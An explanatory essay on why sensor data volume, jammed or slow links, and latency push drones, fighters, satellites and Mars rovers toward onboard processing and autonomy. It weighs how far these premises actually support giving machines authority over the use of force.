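# Why data volume and limited communications push military and distributed systems toward onboard AI autonomy

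## What the argument says

Aircraft, drones, ships and satellites carry sensors, and a person or machine has to act on the data they collect. The operator of a remotely piloted drone does this over a radio link, sometimes from another continent. Many military planners now argue that such links carry too little data, are too slow and are too easy to disrupt, so machines must process data and make decisions where they are. This is usually called onboard autonomy. Engineers make a similar argument about civilian computers spread across slow networks, but it matters most for armed machines.

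The argument starts from the fact that sensors can collect far more data than a system shares, as on the F-35, a single-seat stealth fighter. *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (Lemons, Carrington and colleagues, 2018), written by engineers at the jet's maker, Lockheed Martin, describes a radar, an electronic warfare suite with twelve wideband receivers, a targeting camera, six infrared cameras that together cover every direction, and a radio and navigation system. The targeting camera's detector has 1,024 by 1,024 elements, so a single frame holds over a million values. The jet sends far less data to the rest of its flight. Onboard software merges the measurements into tracks, each of which estimates where one object is and how it is moving. The jet transmits each track with a measure of its uncertainty, some features that help to identify the object, and some data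 on the radio signals the jet has picked up. In three dimensions, position and velocity take six numbers and their uncertainty another 21, so the jet can send roughly 27 numbers per object, plus the identifying features and signal data, instead of millions of pixels.

Sending even those is risky. Brookings' *AI in the aether* lists locating an adversary's radios and radars as part of electronic warfare, along with jamming, and a stealth aircraft that transmits freely gives away the position that its shape conceals. The F-35's designers therefore gave it directional antennas, signals that are hard to intercept, and emission control, which limits what the aircraft transmits. Over hostile territory, its pilot has a great deal of information but good reason not to transmit it.

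### The premises

Generalised from one jet to armed forces as a whole, the argument runs like this:

1. Sensors produce more data than links can carry.
2. Links are slow, jammed or absent when a force needs them most.
3. Some decisions cannot wait.
4. Computers on board can now make those decisions.
5. Therefore the decisions move on board.

Most of this argument is at least a decade old. The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, named rapid decision-making, high volumes of data and intermittent communications among the problems that autonomy could ease. In the same year Redfield, an official at the US Naval Research Laboratory, made the point about communications more bluntly when discussing spacecraft in AFCEA's *Autonomous Systems to Surge for Defense Operations*: "We're being driven to autonomy because of the communications limitations." Redfield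 added that people in the space field had not asked for autonomy.

The fourth premise, about onboard computers, has changed most since then. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that in May 2024 software flew an F-16 through hard manoeuvres at more than 550 miles an hour, in pursuit of a crewed jet, with the Secretary of the Air Force in the cockpit. Flying is only part of a fighter's work, though. Defense Daily's *AI Maturity for Fighter Missions Looms As Big Challenge for CCA*, from October 2026, describes the maturity of AI for whole fighter missions as a significant challenge for the Air Force's own programme of uncrewed jets. The premise is therefore true of some decisions and doubtful for others, and anyone who uses it should list which.

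### Bandwidth, latency, edge and cloud

A *data link* is the radio, laser or cable connection between a vehicle and other vehicles or its operators. *Bandwidth* here means the rate at which a link can carry data, in bits per second. Tyler Saltsman, whose start-up Edgerunner AI is developing an onboard tool for the US Navy, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Key to Long Range Kill Chains?* that a ship's sensors can generate more than 150 terabytes a day, 90 percent of it noise. Spread evenly over 24 hours, that is about 14 billion bits per second. Removing the noise would still leave about 1.4 billion, so Saltsman wants to analyze the data on the ship as well as filter it there.

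*Latency* is delay: the time between sending a message and its arrival, or between an event and the response to it. A link can have plenty of bandwidth and still be late. At the same conference panel Michael Geist, of the satellite operator SES, described a ground unit that asks for a picture of a possible target nearby. The raw satellite image is much too large for the unit's radio. If a computer in orbit shrinks the image first, Geist said, the whole exchange can take seconds to a minute; if the data goes down to a ground station for processing and back up again, it takes 10 to 20 minutes or more. A lorry doing 60 kilometres an hour covers 10 to 20 kilometres in that time. (Both speakers sell the remedy they recommend.)

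Some threats leave less than a minute to respond. Naval Aviation News' *Fiber Optic Equipping Critical for Avionic Systems* (2025) gives the hypothetical case of missiles closing on an aircraft at five times the speed of sound. A pilot who detects them 80 miles away has one to two minutes to respond, but a pilot who detects them at 20 miles has only 15 to 20 seconds.

*Jamming* can also disrupt communications. It means transmitting interference so that a receiver cannot recover the wanted signal, and it can make an adequate link useless without warning.

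*Edge* computing runs on or near the device that senses and acts, while *cloud* computing runs in distant data centres reached over a network. The distinction came up in contract negotiations in early 2026 between AI companies and the Pentagon over how it might use their models. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because it supplies the models only through the cloud, and such weapons "would require edge deployment". Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons, was fairly sympathetic to that reasoning when Schneider interviewed him for *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Horowitz said that a weapon that has to work without its operators will generally have no data link, and so cannot reach the cloud.

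Anthropic, a rival AI company, reportedly disagreed. According to Hvylya's *A Gradient, Not a Wall*, which relays reporting by The Atlantic, the company pointed out that networks now connect battlefield drones to cloud data centres, and that a military will always want its drones connected to its most capable models. Both sides can be right, because a model in the cloud cannot run a weapon that has lost its link but can still influence what the weapon does while the link holds.

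### Three things that can move on board

People who conclude that "decisions" must be made on board use the word in at least three senses, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from switching between them.

*Onboard processing* means turning sensor data into detections, tracks or summaries on the vehicle itself. The F-35's sensor fusion software, for example, merges several sensors' measurements into one estimate of what is where. About once a second, it also checks each track for missing information and automatically tasks a sensor to fill the gap, but it leaves the tactics to the pilot.

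*Onboard control* means steering, navigating and reacting without commands from outside the vehicle. In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter sent broad tactical instructions to a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet built by Anduril. Software on the uncrewed jet turned these into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*.

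*Onboard authority over force* means that the machine, not a person, selects the target and starts the attack. According to Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), US policy calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some weapons can already do this. The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that defends warships against missiles. Horowitz explained that when too many missiles come in at once, an operator can switch on an algorithm that picks and shoots at them automatically. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx with the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems and the Harpy, a munition that loiters in the air before it attacks. The paper is by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to limit such weapons.

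Now take the premises one at a time and see how far each one reaches.

The volume of data is a good reason for onboard processing but for very little else. Once software has reduced a day of video to one suspicious vehicle, a low-bandwidth link can carry the remaining question, and a yes or no takes almost no bandwidth. Mobility Engineering Technology's *How AI And Supervised Autonomy Will Change Combat* describes uncrewed aircraft that work roughly this way. They fly themselves, run their own sensors, and transmit in short bursts when they detect particular military units that people specified beforehand. The people handling the data can also be a bottleneck. Lemons and colleagues present the F-35's fusion mainly as relief for a pilot who used to spend precious minutes adjusting the radar. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that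 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, said on 1 December 2026 that the service risks drowning people in data "once we get it all connected". Perfect links would make that problem worse. Cropsey nonetheless spoke throughout of an individual responsible for the lethal decisions.

The risk of losing a communications link is a reason for onboard control. In *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, Goncharuk (2025) gives an example that involves no weapon, in which a robot's radio fails while it is carrying a wounded soldier. If the robot stops, it may leave the soldier in the line of fire, so it needs to be able to find its own way back. An armed drone that loses its link also needs a way to respond, but attacking is only one option. Andreas Hellander, who runs Scaleout, a company that builds software for AI at the edge, listed others in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from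 designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*. Depending on the mission, the drone may return, hold, land or continue a bounded task. Hellander called operating without a connection a matter of resilience, and operating without human authority a policy, legal and ethical decision.

If every armed drone goes home when it is jammed, jammers are a complete defence against armed drones, and the enemy will buy many of them. Horowitz called it an "absolute necessity" for forces that face heavy jamming to have weapons that can finish the last kilometre alone, as some Ukrainian drones now do. But if a person picked the target before the link went down, the weapon only steers itself over that last kilometre, which is onboard control. Horowitz also described a munition that flies to an area, looks for Russian tanks with an image classifier and destroys the first one it recognises. In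 that case the machine also finds the target, and a person has approved only the category and the place. Jamming gives commanders a reason to want the second weapon, but it doesn't affect whether the classifier can tell a tank from a tractor or whether it should be used to find targets.

Of the argument's premises, shortage of time comes closest to supporting onboard authority over force, as the Phalanx shows. But the Phalanx's operators are on the same ship, so it needs that authority because people react too slowly, not because of a long-distance link. When a few seconds are available, the same premise supports putting a person at the scene. Air Force pilot Stolee argued in Breaking Defense's *F-22, F-35 Outsmart Test Ranges, AWACS* (2016) that sensor fusion and sharing let commanders delegate decisions "down to individual cockpits". Pietrucha (2015), in *Why the Next Fighter Will Be Manned,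 and the One After That*, argued that fighters should keep their crews because remote pilots face lags of up to three seconds and their links are open to attack.

Pietrucha's best evidence is a strike over Serbia in 1999. Two airmen in an F-15E were guiding a bomb by remote control towards a reported radar when, twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened to show a tower and then a church. With three seconds left, they steered the bomb into an empty field. A three-second lag would have used up a third of the nine seconds they had to work out what they were seeing. Pietrucha underestimated software's ability to fly a fighter, but this example does not depend on that judgment. It also shows that a person can be nearby without being on board the weapon, since the airmen were watching through a link to the bomb that was good enough for the task.

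Limited communications alone do not establish that decisions about whom to kill need to move on board. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2024) argues within a single paragraph that jamming will sometimes succeed, so the military will need machines that decide for themselves what to destroy and whom to kill. That conclusion requires two further premises: the machine is good enough at telling targets from everything else, and it is acceptable for a machine to decide whom to kill.

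### Who makes the argument and who resists it

Officials make this argument, but they don't all agree. Brown, writing for the US Air Force's Air University, describes an internal struggle in the service over how much of its future force should fly autonomously, and says some leaders doubt that fully autonomous tactical aircraft are feasible or wise.

The analyst Horowitz accepts the case for last-kilometre autonomy but insists that humans remain responsible and accountable for the use of force, whatever the weapon. Caitlin Lee, then at the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, goes further. In Breaking Defense's *For UAS to operate in contested airspace, autonomy is key*, Lee says that having a data link at all is a vulnerability. Militaries can either make the link very robust and keep fighting the jammers, or let the machine make some decisions on its own. Lee thinks removing the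 human from the loop is operationally better if harm to civilians and friendly forces can be minimised or eliminated. That condition is hard to meet, and Lee acknowledges that the policy questions are hard too. According to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, jamming and other defences against drones are likely to make the need for fully autonomous weapons more urgent.

The most sweeping versions of the argument come from companies with a commercial interest in it. Goncharuk, whose firm A19Lab develops autonomous systems for drones and robots, argues that without a dependable link or satellite navigation, the only option is a machine that can operate on its own, and hopes that systems will choose their own missions within five years. Goncharuk quotes Horowitz in support, but Horowitz's point, that jamming makes AI-enabled weapons necessary, is much narrower. The drone maker AeroVironment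 has a piece on its website titled *Against Near Peers, Unmanned Systems Must Maintain Autonomy Even When Contested* (2022). Commercial interest doesn't make these companies wrong, but it is a reason to check which of the three meanings each has evidence for and which it is advertising.

The argument faces two different kinds of objection. The first is that the communication links should be fixed. Cantwell (2021), drawing on experience with the RQ-4D, a large surveillance drone, holds that the importance of an assured data link "cannot be overstated", and warns that each new sensor or automatic input costs millions of dollars to build and certify. Doodle Labs, which makes radios, says that a drone without a resilient connection is "just a sophisticated projectile". Both dispute the second premise, that communications are limited, or at least that they will remain so. Better radios would settle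 the matter in their favour.

The other group holds that no technical constraint settles who may decide to kill, so better radios would not resolve its objection. In a letter publicised by Americans for Responsible Innovation in April 2026, faith leaders state that such a decision "must never be delegated to a machine". Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) urges governments at the United Nations to push back against the Pentagon's course. Someone in this group can accept that there is too much data to transmit, that the link is down and that time is short, and still reject the conclusion that a machine should make the decision.

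*Hands on the Trigger* raises a more practical objection. It calls lost communications the strongest operational case for taking people out of the immediate loop, but notes that without communications nobody can recall a weapon that has made a mistake.

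## How sensor data outruns the link

The premise that sensors produce more data than links can carry comes down to arithmetic. For a given signal strength, noise level and slice of the radio spectrum, there is a maximum rate at which any radio can send data reliably, however good its design. Shannon (1949), in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, gave the formula:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the link's capacity in bits per second. B is the channel width in hertz, the range of radio frequencies that the signal occupies. S is the average power of the received signal, and N is the power of the noise in the same channel. A sufficiently elaborate code can make errors as rare as the user likes at data rates below C, but not at rates above it.

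Shannon's proof is geometrical. It takes 2BT numbers to describe a signal that lasts T seconds, so each possible signal is a point in a space of 2BT dimensions. Noise pushes the point a short distance in a random direction, and the receiver has to work out where it started. Each signal therefore needs a ball to itself, with a radius that depends on the noise power. All these balls must fit inside one big ball, whose radius depends on the signal and noise power together. The volume of the big ball divided by that of a small one is (1 + S/N) to the power BT, which is the largest number of messages that the receiver can tell apart. The base-2 logarithm of that number is the number of bits that fit into T seconds, and dividing it by T gives the formula.

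A jammer adds noise at the receiver. If the jamming power there is J, the signal-to-noise ratio falls from S/N to S/(N + J). *Energy-Efficient UAV Covert Communications via Metaheuristic Optimization* (2026) models a drone's link under jamming this way.

A channel 1 MHz wide, with a signal 100 times as strong as the noise, can carry at most 6.7 Mbit/s. If jamming leaves the signal only a tenth as strong as the noise and jamming combined, the limit drops to 0.14 Mbit/s. If received power falls with the square of distance, as *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative UAV Relay Networks under Jamming Atatcks* (2025) assumes, a jammer no stronger than the drone's own transmitter can cause this drop by being a little over three times closer to the receiver than the drone is.

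Because of the logarithm, capacity has fallen only about 48-fold while the signal-to-interference ratio has fallen a thousandfold. The radio could regain its old rate by spreading the same power over a channel about 50 times as wide, if the jammer had no extra power and 50 MHz of free spectrum were available.

The figure of 0.14 Mbit/s is probably optimistic, for two reasons. First, Shannon pointed out that when a system works close to the limit, errors multiply very quickly once the noise exceeds the level its designers planned for. A radio set up for 6.7 Mbit/s will therefore fail under this jamming unless it can switch to a slower code. Second, the jammer may send a false signal instead of noise. In the classic model that *The Arbitrarily Varying Channel with Colored Gaussian Noise* (2019) builds on, reliable communication requires a signal stronger than the jamming, because a stronger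 jammer can imitate the signal. *Capacity of Gaussian Arbitrarily-Varying Fading Channels* (2021) uses the same approach in a proof, where the jammer sends a valid message from the radio's own codebook. This is a worst case, because the jammer has to know the codebook.

For comparison, uncompressed high-definition video needs about 1.5 Gbit/s. TV Technology's *The 1.485Gb/s HDTV SDI interface* describes this common rate for studio equipment, and a guide from SMPTE (2021), the television engineers' standards body, assigns 1080-line video at 30 frames a second to that type of connection. One second of this video would take nearly four minutes to cross the clean channel and three hours to cross the jammed one.

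### What the sensors produce

Some military sensors produce far more than that. An older example is ARGUS-IS, a wide-area camera that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA developed from about 2007. According to *A next-generation system enables persistent surveillance of wide areas*, written while the camera was still under development, it combined 368 imaging chips of five megapixels each. New Atlas calculated that at 12 frames a second and 12 bits per pixel it would produce 32.4 gigabytes a second, or about 259 Gbit/s. Its data link ran at 274 Mbit/s, so the camera collected roughly 950 times as much data as the link could carry.

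The designers dealt with this mostly by sending only parts of the image. Users on the ground chose at least 65 small video windows, each 640 by 480 pixels, and equipment on the aircraft cut those out, compressed them and transmitted them. Together, 65 windows hold about 20 million pixels, or about one percent of the full image, so selection reduced the data some ninetyfold and compression had to reduce it only by another factor of ten or so. Software was also meant to find every moving vehicle-sized object in view and send a small image of each, without users having to select them.

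Robinson's *Sensor, Listening Device Integration Provide Battlefield Intelligence Boon* cites a defence official on Constant Hawk, an earlier camera that the US Army flew over Iraq without a data link. After the aircraft landed, a disc of its recordings went to Germany for analysis, and the results often came back too late to be useful. Angel Fire, which followed, sent images over a link in real time during the fighting in Fallujah, but the data soon overwhelmed the Marines who received it. For Blue Devil, a later system in Afghanistan, the Air Force placed a team of analysts with the troops to receive the data, which commanders liked a great deal. Blue Devil still depended on a working link, with a range of about 120 miles, but it shows that the problem was partly a shortage of analysts and that more of them in the right place could help.

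Saltsman's figure of 150 terabytes a day for a ship's sensors, about 14 Gbit/s, deserves more caution because it comes from a vendor. If it is right, a link with a signal 100 times stronger than the noise would need a channel about 2.1 GHz wide to carry everything. Removing the 90 percent of the data that Saltsman called noise would leave about as much as one uncompressed high-definition video stream, which broadcasters routinely compress to a few megabits per second. Whether a ship's data would compress as well depends on which sensors it comes from, which Saltsman did not specify.

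### Satellites, where nobody is jamming

Satellites that photograph the Earth also collect more data than they can send, even when no enemy is involved. Clouds spoil many of their pictures, and the spoiled ones take as long to send as clear ones. The European Space Agency (ESA) tried filtering out cloudy images on board Φ-sat-1, a mission that began in 2020. *CloudScout* (2020) describes the neural network that sorts the images so that the satellite sends only those with less than 70 percent cloud. The network classified 92 percent of test images correctly.

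The mission's requirements were much stricter about rejecting good images than about keeping cloudy ones. The network could wrongly reject no more than 1.2 percent of images, "to avoid the loss of potentially good images", and in testing it wrongly rejected 1 percent. Most of its errors were therefore cloudy images that it let through, which wasted bandwidth without losing useful data. ESA's *Cloud mask from ɸ-sat-1* (2020) reports that the filter worked in orbit and made better use of the link.

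NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has gone further and let software choose which pictures to take. The lab's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) describes how this method, called Dynamic Targeting, was first tested in flight in July 2025. CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized satellite, tilted forward to photograph the ground about 500 kilometres ahead. Onboard software looked for clouds in that image and planned where to point the camera, while the satellite tilted back to photograph the clear areas as it passed over them. The whole sequence took 60 to 90 seconds, with no human involved. Clouds can block the view as much as two-thirds of the time, so the method could avoid many unusable images.

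Even inside the satellite, data moved too slowly for dynamic targeting. *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025), written before the test, explained that the camera could normally take minutes to pass an image to the processor, when the method needed seconds. To speed this up, the team considered reading out only some of the pixels or colour bands. Japan's GOSAT-2 satellite already routinely steers one of its instruments away from clouds, but *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025) cautions that sensors agile enough for dynamic targeting are rare.

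Sending the data to the ground for a decision would have taken too long. Geist, the satellite-company executive, estimated that going through a ground station takes 10 to 20 minutes or more, while processing in orbit takes a minute at most. CogniSAT-6 moves at 7.5 kilometres a second, so it would travel 4,500 to 9,000 kilometres in 10 to 20 minutes. Time is therefore as much a constraint as bandwidth, but it justifies deciding onboard only because the decision is about where to point a camera.

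A satellite that processes data on board can also use data from other satellites. *Dynamic Targeting of Satellite Observations Using Supplemental Geostationary Satellite Data* (2026) supplements what the satellite's own sensor can see ahead with data from geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and see a large part of the globe. Onboard processing can also be slow. Albani, Melega and Longepe (2026) report in *The ESA Φsat-2 mission* that Φ-sat-2, ESA's next satellite in the series, takes about 12 acquisitions a day and spends up to 45 minutes processing.

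### Making the data smaller

Shannon recognized in 1949 that how far data can shrink depends on what the recipient needs. Successive television frames are nearly identical, so a transmitter can send less data without losing information by sending mostly the differences. Shrinking the data further means losing some information. An exact copy of a continuous signal, such as a sound wave, would take an infinite number of bits, and the number becomes finite only if the receiver tolerates some error. Shannon also observed that some differences between messages don't matter to the recipient. For example, the ear hardly notices certain shifts in the timing, or phase, of sound waves, so a telephone system can treat sounds that differ only in those shifts as the same message and send fewer numbers.

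Ordinary image compression applies this to the eye. Sending detections instead of images applies it to the task. If a commander only wants to know which aircraft are on an airfield, two photographs of the same aircraft in different light amount to the same message, and a list will do. He and Xu (2026), in *SAT-Edge-Agent*, built a prototype of such a system for satellites and ran it on the ground. From one test image it returned seven aircraft, each with a type, a confidence score, an outline and a position. That is about 14 numbers per aircraft, or roughly a hundred in all, in place of an image with many thousands of pixels. The detector took 0.86 seconds. The full request, including a summary in plain English, took 29. He and Xu did not measure whether the detections were correct, so their result concerns how such a system fits together and how fast it runs. (The F-35's tracks are an older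 version of the same idea.)

Software can also learn to compress data. ESA Φ-lab, the agency's innovation laboratory, describes a system called RaVAEn that turns large image files into 128 numbers. A second, very small program then looks for clouds using only those numbers. The project's lead said that RaVAEn keeps "only the most relevant and informative content", but that description doesn't specify what the content is relevant to.

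*Semantic communication* means sending the meaning of data instead of the data itself. *A Communication-Centric 6G–LLM Architecture for Scalable Tactical Autonomous Defense Vehicle Networks* (Khurshid, Javaid and Saeed, 2026) simulates up to 30 military vehicles, each producing 3 to 7 megabytes of sensor data a second. With 30 vehicles, the conventional system transmits 151.9 megabytes a second over a 5G mobile network to a distant cloud. In the proposed system, software on each vehicle detects objects, a language model on a nearby server condenses the results into short messages, and a 6G network carries them. This reduces traffic by 88.6 percent, to 17.3 megabytes a second.

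The comparison favours the new system. The baseline sends all data raw, and simple summarising rules without a language model already save 71.3 percent. The simulated 6G network meets its planners' performance targets under stable conditions. The simulated jamming is mild, with a 10 to 12 percent probability of making the signal-to-noise ratio three to ten times worse, whereas the jammer in the example above made it a thousand times worse. Even 17.3 megabytes a second is 138 Mbit/s, about twenty times what the clean 1 MHz channel could carry.

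The figures also look odd. Khurshid and colleagues limit each vehicle to under 512 bytes per round of coordination. At that size, 17.3 megabytes a second would mean more than a thousand messages a second from every vehicle. Either the vehicles send messages that often or most of the remaining traffic is something else. The general claim that descriptions take far less bandwidth than raw data barely depends on the simulation, but the exact percentage shouldn't be relied on much.

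### What the person at the other end gets to see

All this makes a strong case for onboard processing, but a person can still make the decision, even over the jammed 0.14 Mbit/s channel. That channel could carry more than 30 messages of 512 bytes every second, far more than anyone can read. It could also send a still image as evidence in a little over two seconds, at 640 by 480 pixels and compressed to one bit per pixel, and a person could look at it and send back a yes or no. A person can't decide this way if the link carries nothing at all or if the answer would come too late, but neither problem depends on how much data the sensors produce.

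A sceptic can reply that software has made most of the decisions before the message arrives. Khurshid and colleagues give a sample message with five fields. It identifies a hostile vehicle, reports a confidence of 0.91, gives the vehicle's position, names the mission as defending a checkpoint, and recommends intercepting the vehicle. The recipient can approve or refuse but has nothing to check the message against. Software has already judged that the object is a vehicle and that it is hostile, which are the judgments a human was supposed to make. As safeguards, neighbouring vehicles compare their interpretations, and a low confidence score can trigger a request for human confirmation. Neither safeguard would catch a high-confidence mistake that the neighbours share.

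In Pietrucha's story of the bomb over Serbia, the airmen steered away because they saw a church. If they had received the words "radar, confidence 0.91" instead of a picture, they would have had no reason to steer away.

Omissions are harder to catch than false alarms, because a false alarm at least reaches someone. According to *Warfighters to get improved 'eyes in the sky'* (Miles, 2010), the processing on ARGUS-IS reduced the data to "what's most valuable to warfighters, such as movement or changes on the ground". A family sitting still in a courtyard fits neither category, so if nobody had placed a video window over that courtyard, an operator could study the vehicles next to it for an hour without learning that the family was there. The problem extends beyond ARGUS-IS. *Sensor fusion meets edge computing for real-time ops* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports that modern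 wide-area systems increasingly use onboard processing to detect changes and track movement before they transmit.

People do make these decisions, but they make them early and without seeing the scene. For Φ-sat-1, people chose 70 percent cloud as the cut-off and 1.2 percent as the acceptable rate of wrongly rejected images. The engineers had no pictures from the new camera to train on, so they adapted pictures from another satellite, and they knew that clouds over ice or salt lakes would be difficult. A mistake meant losing one photograph. Software that looks for military targets needs a similar confidence threshold for reporting anything, and the officer who approves an attack may not know where its designers set it.

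The sceptic is right that having a person on the link is not enough, and a military that advertises one should have to say what that person sees. But this is a reason to improve the filter and the message, and neither improvement requires giving the machine authority over force. The system can send the picture with the label. The person can ask for another view, as ARGUS-IS users could by moving a window. The software can also rank material instead of deleting it. Albani and colleagues, for example, describe cloud detection on Φ-sat-2 as a way to set downlink priorities.

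People can also check what the filter does if they see more than its output. ESA originally planned to send down only the results from Φ-sat-2's AI applications. According to ESA's *Φsat-2 begins science phase for AI Earth images* (2025), the team then decided to give users the fuller image data as well, to help developers train and improve the software. A drone under jamming lacks ESA's quiet link and ample time, but it could still send one randomly chosen rejected image a minute, as a small compressed still, using less than 4 percent of the jammed channel.

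## Delay and interruption: which decisions have to be made on the spot

A high-bandwidth link can still deliver a command too late. More bandwidth lets a long message be sent faster, but it doesn't reduce the signal's travel time or the time that encoders, relays and ground networks add. For a command of a few bytes, these make up nearly the whole delay.

Many communications satellites sit in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up. A signal relayed through one travels at least 72,000 kilometres, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* gives one-way delays of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds for drones under satellite control. The delay applies both to the picture sent to the operator and to the response sent back to the aircraft, so the round trip takes half a second to two seconds.

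### Drones under satellite control

For years the US Air Force split each flight of the Predator, an armed drone, between two crews. According to the Air Force, pilots overseas handled launch and recovery "because of satellite delays", and a crew in the United States flew the mission in between. Major Craig Babbitt, who commanded the launch squadron, put the delay at six seconds in an old Air & Space Forces Magazine item. The signal's travel time accounts for only about half a second of that, so equipment and networks probably caused most of the rest.

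The crew on the other side of the world could search for targets and attack them, but landing the aircraft was too urgent to leave to them. A second's delay usually doesn't matter when a crew is watching a building, but it is too long for a pilot who has to correct for a gust just above the runway.

The Air Force has since moved control of the landing onto the aircraft. In *SLR*, Munguia describes how an autopilot takes off and lands the MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, while a distant crew supervises by satellite and can intervene. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reports that a deployment now takes 10 maintainers instead of about 55, though safety still requires a human crew. The crew's interventions travel over the slow satellite link, so they help more with a blocked runway a few miles ahead than with a gust.

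Thirtyacre measured how delay affects pilots flying manually. In a virtual-reality simulator, 29 fighter pilots each fought 12 dogfights with round-trip delays between zero and 1.25 seconds. A score of 1 meant sitting directly behind the opponent and pointing at it, and −1 meant being directly in front. A delay of 0.25 seconds made no significant difference, and pilots often failed to notice it. At 1.25 seconds, the average score fell by 0.41 in fights that began at high speed and by 0.47 in those that began at low speed. In preliminary tests with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots often flew into the ground. Thirtyacre concludes that delays are acceptable for manual flying up to 0.25 seconds but not above 1.25 seconds. Even the fastest satellite round trip takes half a second, which is longer than the range that is clearly acceptable.

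### Mars

When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021, its signals took 11 minutes and 22 seconds to reach Earth, while the landing took about seven minutes. NASA JPL's *Perseverance Rover's Entry, Descent and Landing Profile* explains that the rover would already be on the ground when its controllers heard that it had entered the atmosphere. They could not have steered the landing from Earth, however much bandwidth they had.

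People had chosen the crater, and the mission's press kit from NASA JPL describes what the spacecraft then had to do alone. It opened its parachute based on its distance from the landing target. A downward-facing camera then took three images, and a computer used them to work out a rough position within five seconds. Further images refined that position every second. Finally, the main computer picked the safest site within reach, which could move the touchdown point by up to 600 metres.

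Driving on Mars is easier to supervise because a rover can stop. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres away, so a signal takes about twelve and a half minutes each way, and engineers cannot steer the rover in real time. Planners on Earth send it a list of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Anthropic's Claude models chose the waypoints for two drives, of 210 and 246 metres. Because route planning can wait, the large model did not have to be on Mars. The planning took place on Earth, where engineers checked the commands on a virtual copy of the rover before sending them.

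Until recently, the Perseverance rover often had to wait for people on Earth to work out its position. Errors in its own tracking can add up to as much as 35 metres on a long drive, and if the rover might be near a hazard, it stops until it receives its position from Earth. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026), this can take a day or more. Light needs only about 45 minutes for the round trip even when Mars is at its farthest, so most of the delay comes from infrequent contact and the time people need to match the rover's images to a map. Since February 2026, the rover has been able to match its own panorama to a stored map, which gives its position to within 25 centimetres in about two minutes.

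By October 2026 Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres, a record for another world. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* says that the rover navigated about 90 percent of that distance itself, compared with about 5 percent for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also gives a figure of over 90 percent. But in its breakdown by driving mode, up to December 2025, the rover covered only 75 percent of the distance in the mode that steers around obstacles, and 23 percent following a path from Earth.

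Even when steering itself, the rover keeps out of zones that human planners have marked. When loose sand kept it from reaching some interesting bedrock, the science team decided to go elsewhere. Over five years of growing autonomy, the rover has taken on more of the steering, while people still largely set its goals.

### How few bits control needs

The data-rate theorem, a result in control theory, explains why some of these tasks can tolerate a slow link and others can't. Nair and Evans, and Tatikonda and Mitter, proved different versions of it. The theorem applies to linear systems, in which doubling a deviation doubles its effect on what happens next.

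Suppose that time runs in short, equal steps. The deviation of a vehicle from its intended motion can be split into modes, patterns that each grow or shrink independently. For each mode, λ describes what one step does to the deviation if nobody corrects it, and its size |λ| is the factor by which the deviation grows or shrinks. A mode with |λ| greater than 1 is unstable. To keep the deviation bounded, the link must carry R bits per step, where

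R > Σ log₂|λ|

and the sum runs over the unstable modes only. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) states the threshold in the same form, calling each λ an eigenvalue, its usual name in mathematics.

Suppose a system has a single unstable mode, and its deviation is known only to lie within a range of width L. After one step, the instability makes the range |λ| times as wide, and gusts and other disturbances widen it a little more. A message of R bits can identify which of 2^R equal parts of the range contains the true value. If 2^R is greater than |λ|, each message narrows the range by more than the instability widens it, and the range settles at a finite size. If 2^R is smaller, the range grows without limit, however the controller is designed.

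If an error doubles every tenth of a second, λ is 2 and log₂ 2 is 1, so the link needs just over one bit per step, or just over 10 bits per second. In principle, the jammed channel from the previous section, at 0.14 Mbit/s, could carry about 14,000 times that rate.

If corrections stop for one second, however, the error doubles ten times and becomes 1,024 times as large. A tilt of a hundredth of a degree grows to about ten degrees. A constant delay of one second is nearly as bad. It doesn't raise the number of bits required, but the controller always works from information that is ten doublings old, so the remaining error is more than a thousand times larger. That error is still bounded in the theorem's sense, but it may be large enough for the drone to hit a tree.

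Real links need some margin above the theorem's minimum. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) shows that the required rate also depends on how uncertain the controller's model of the vehicle is, which matters for an aircraft with a damaged wing. Real vehicles are also nonlinear, but the same sum gives the minimum rate for holding many nonlinear systems near a steady state when there is no noise.

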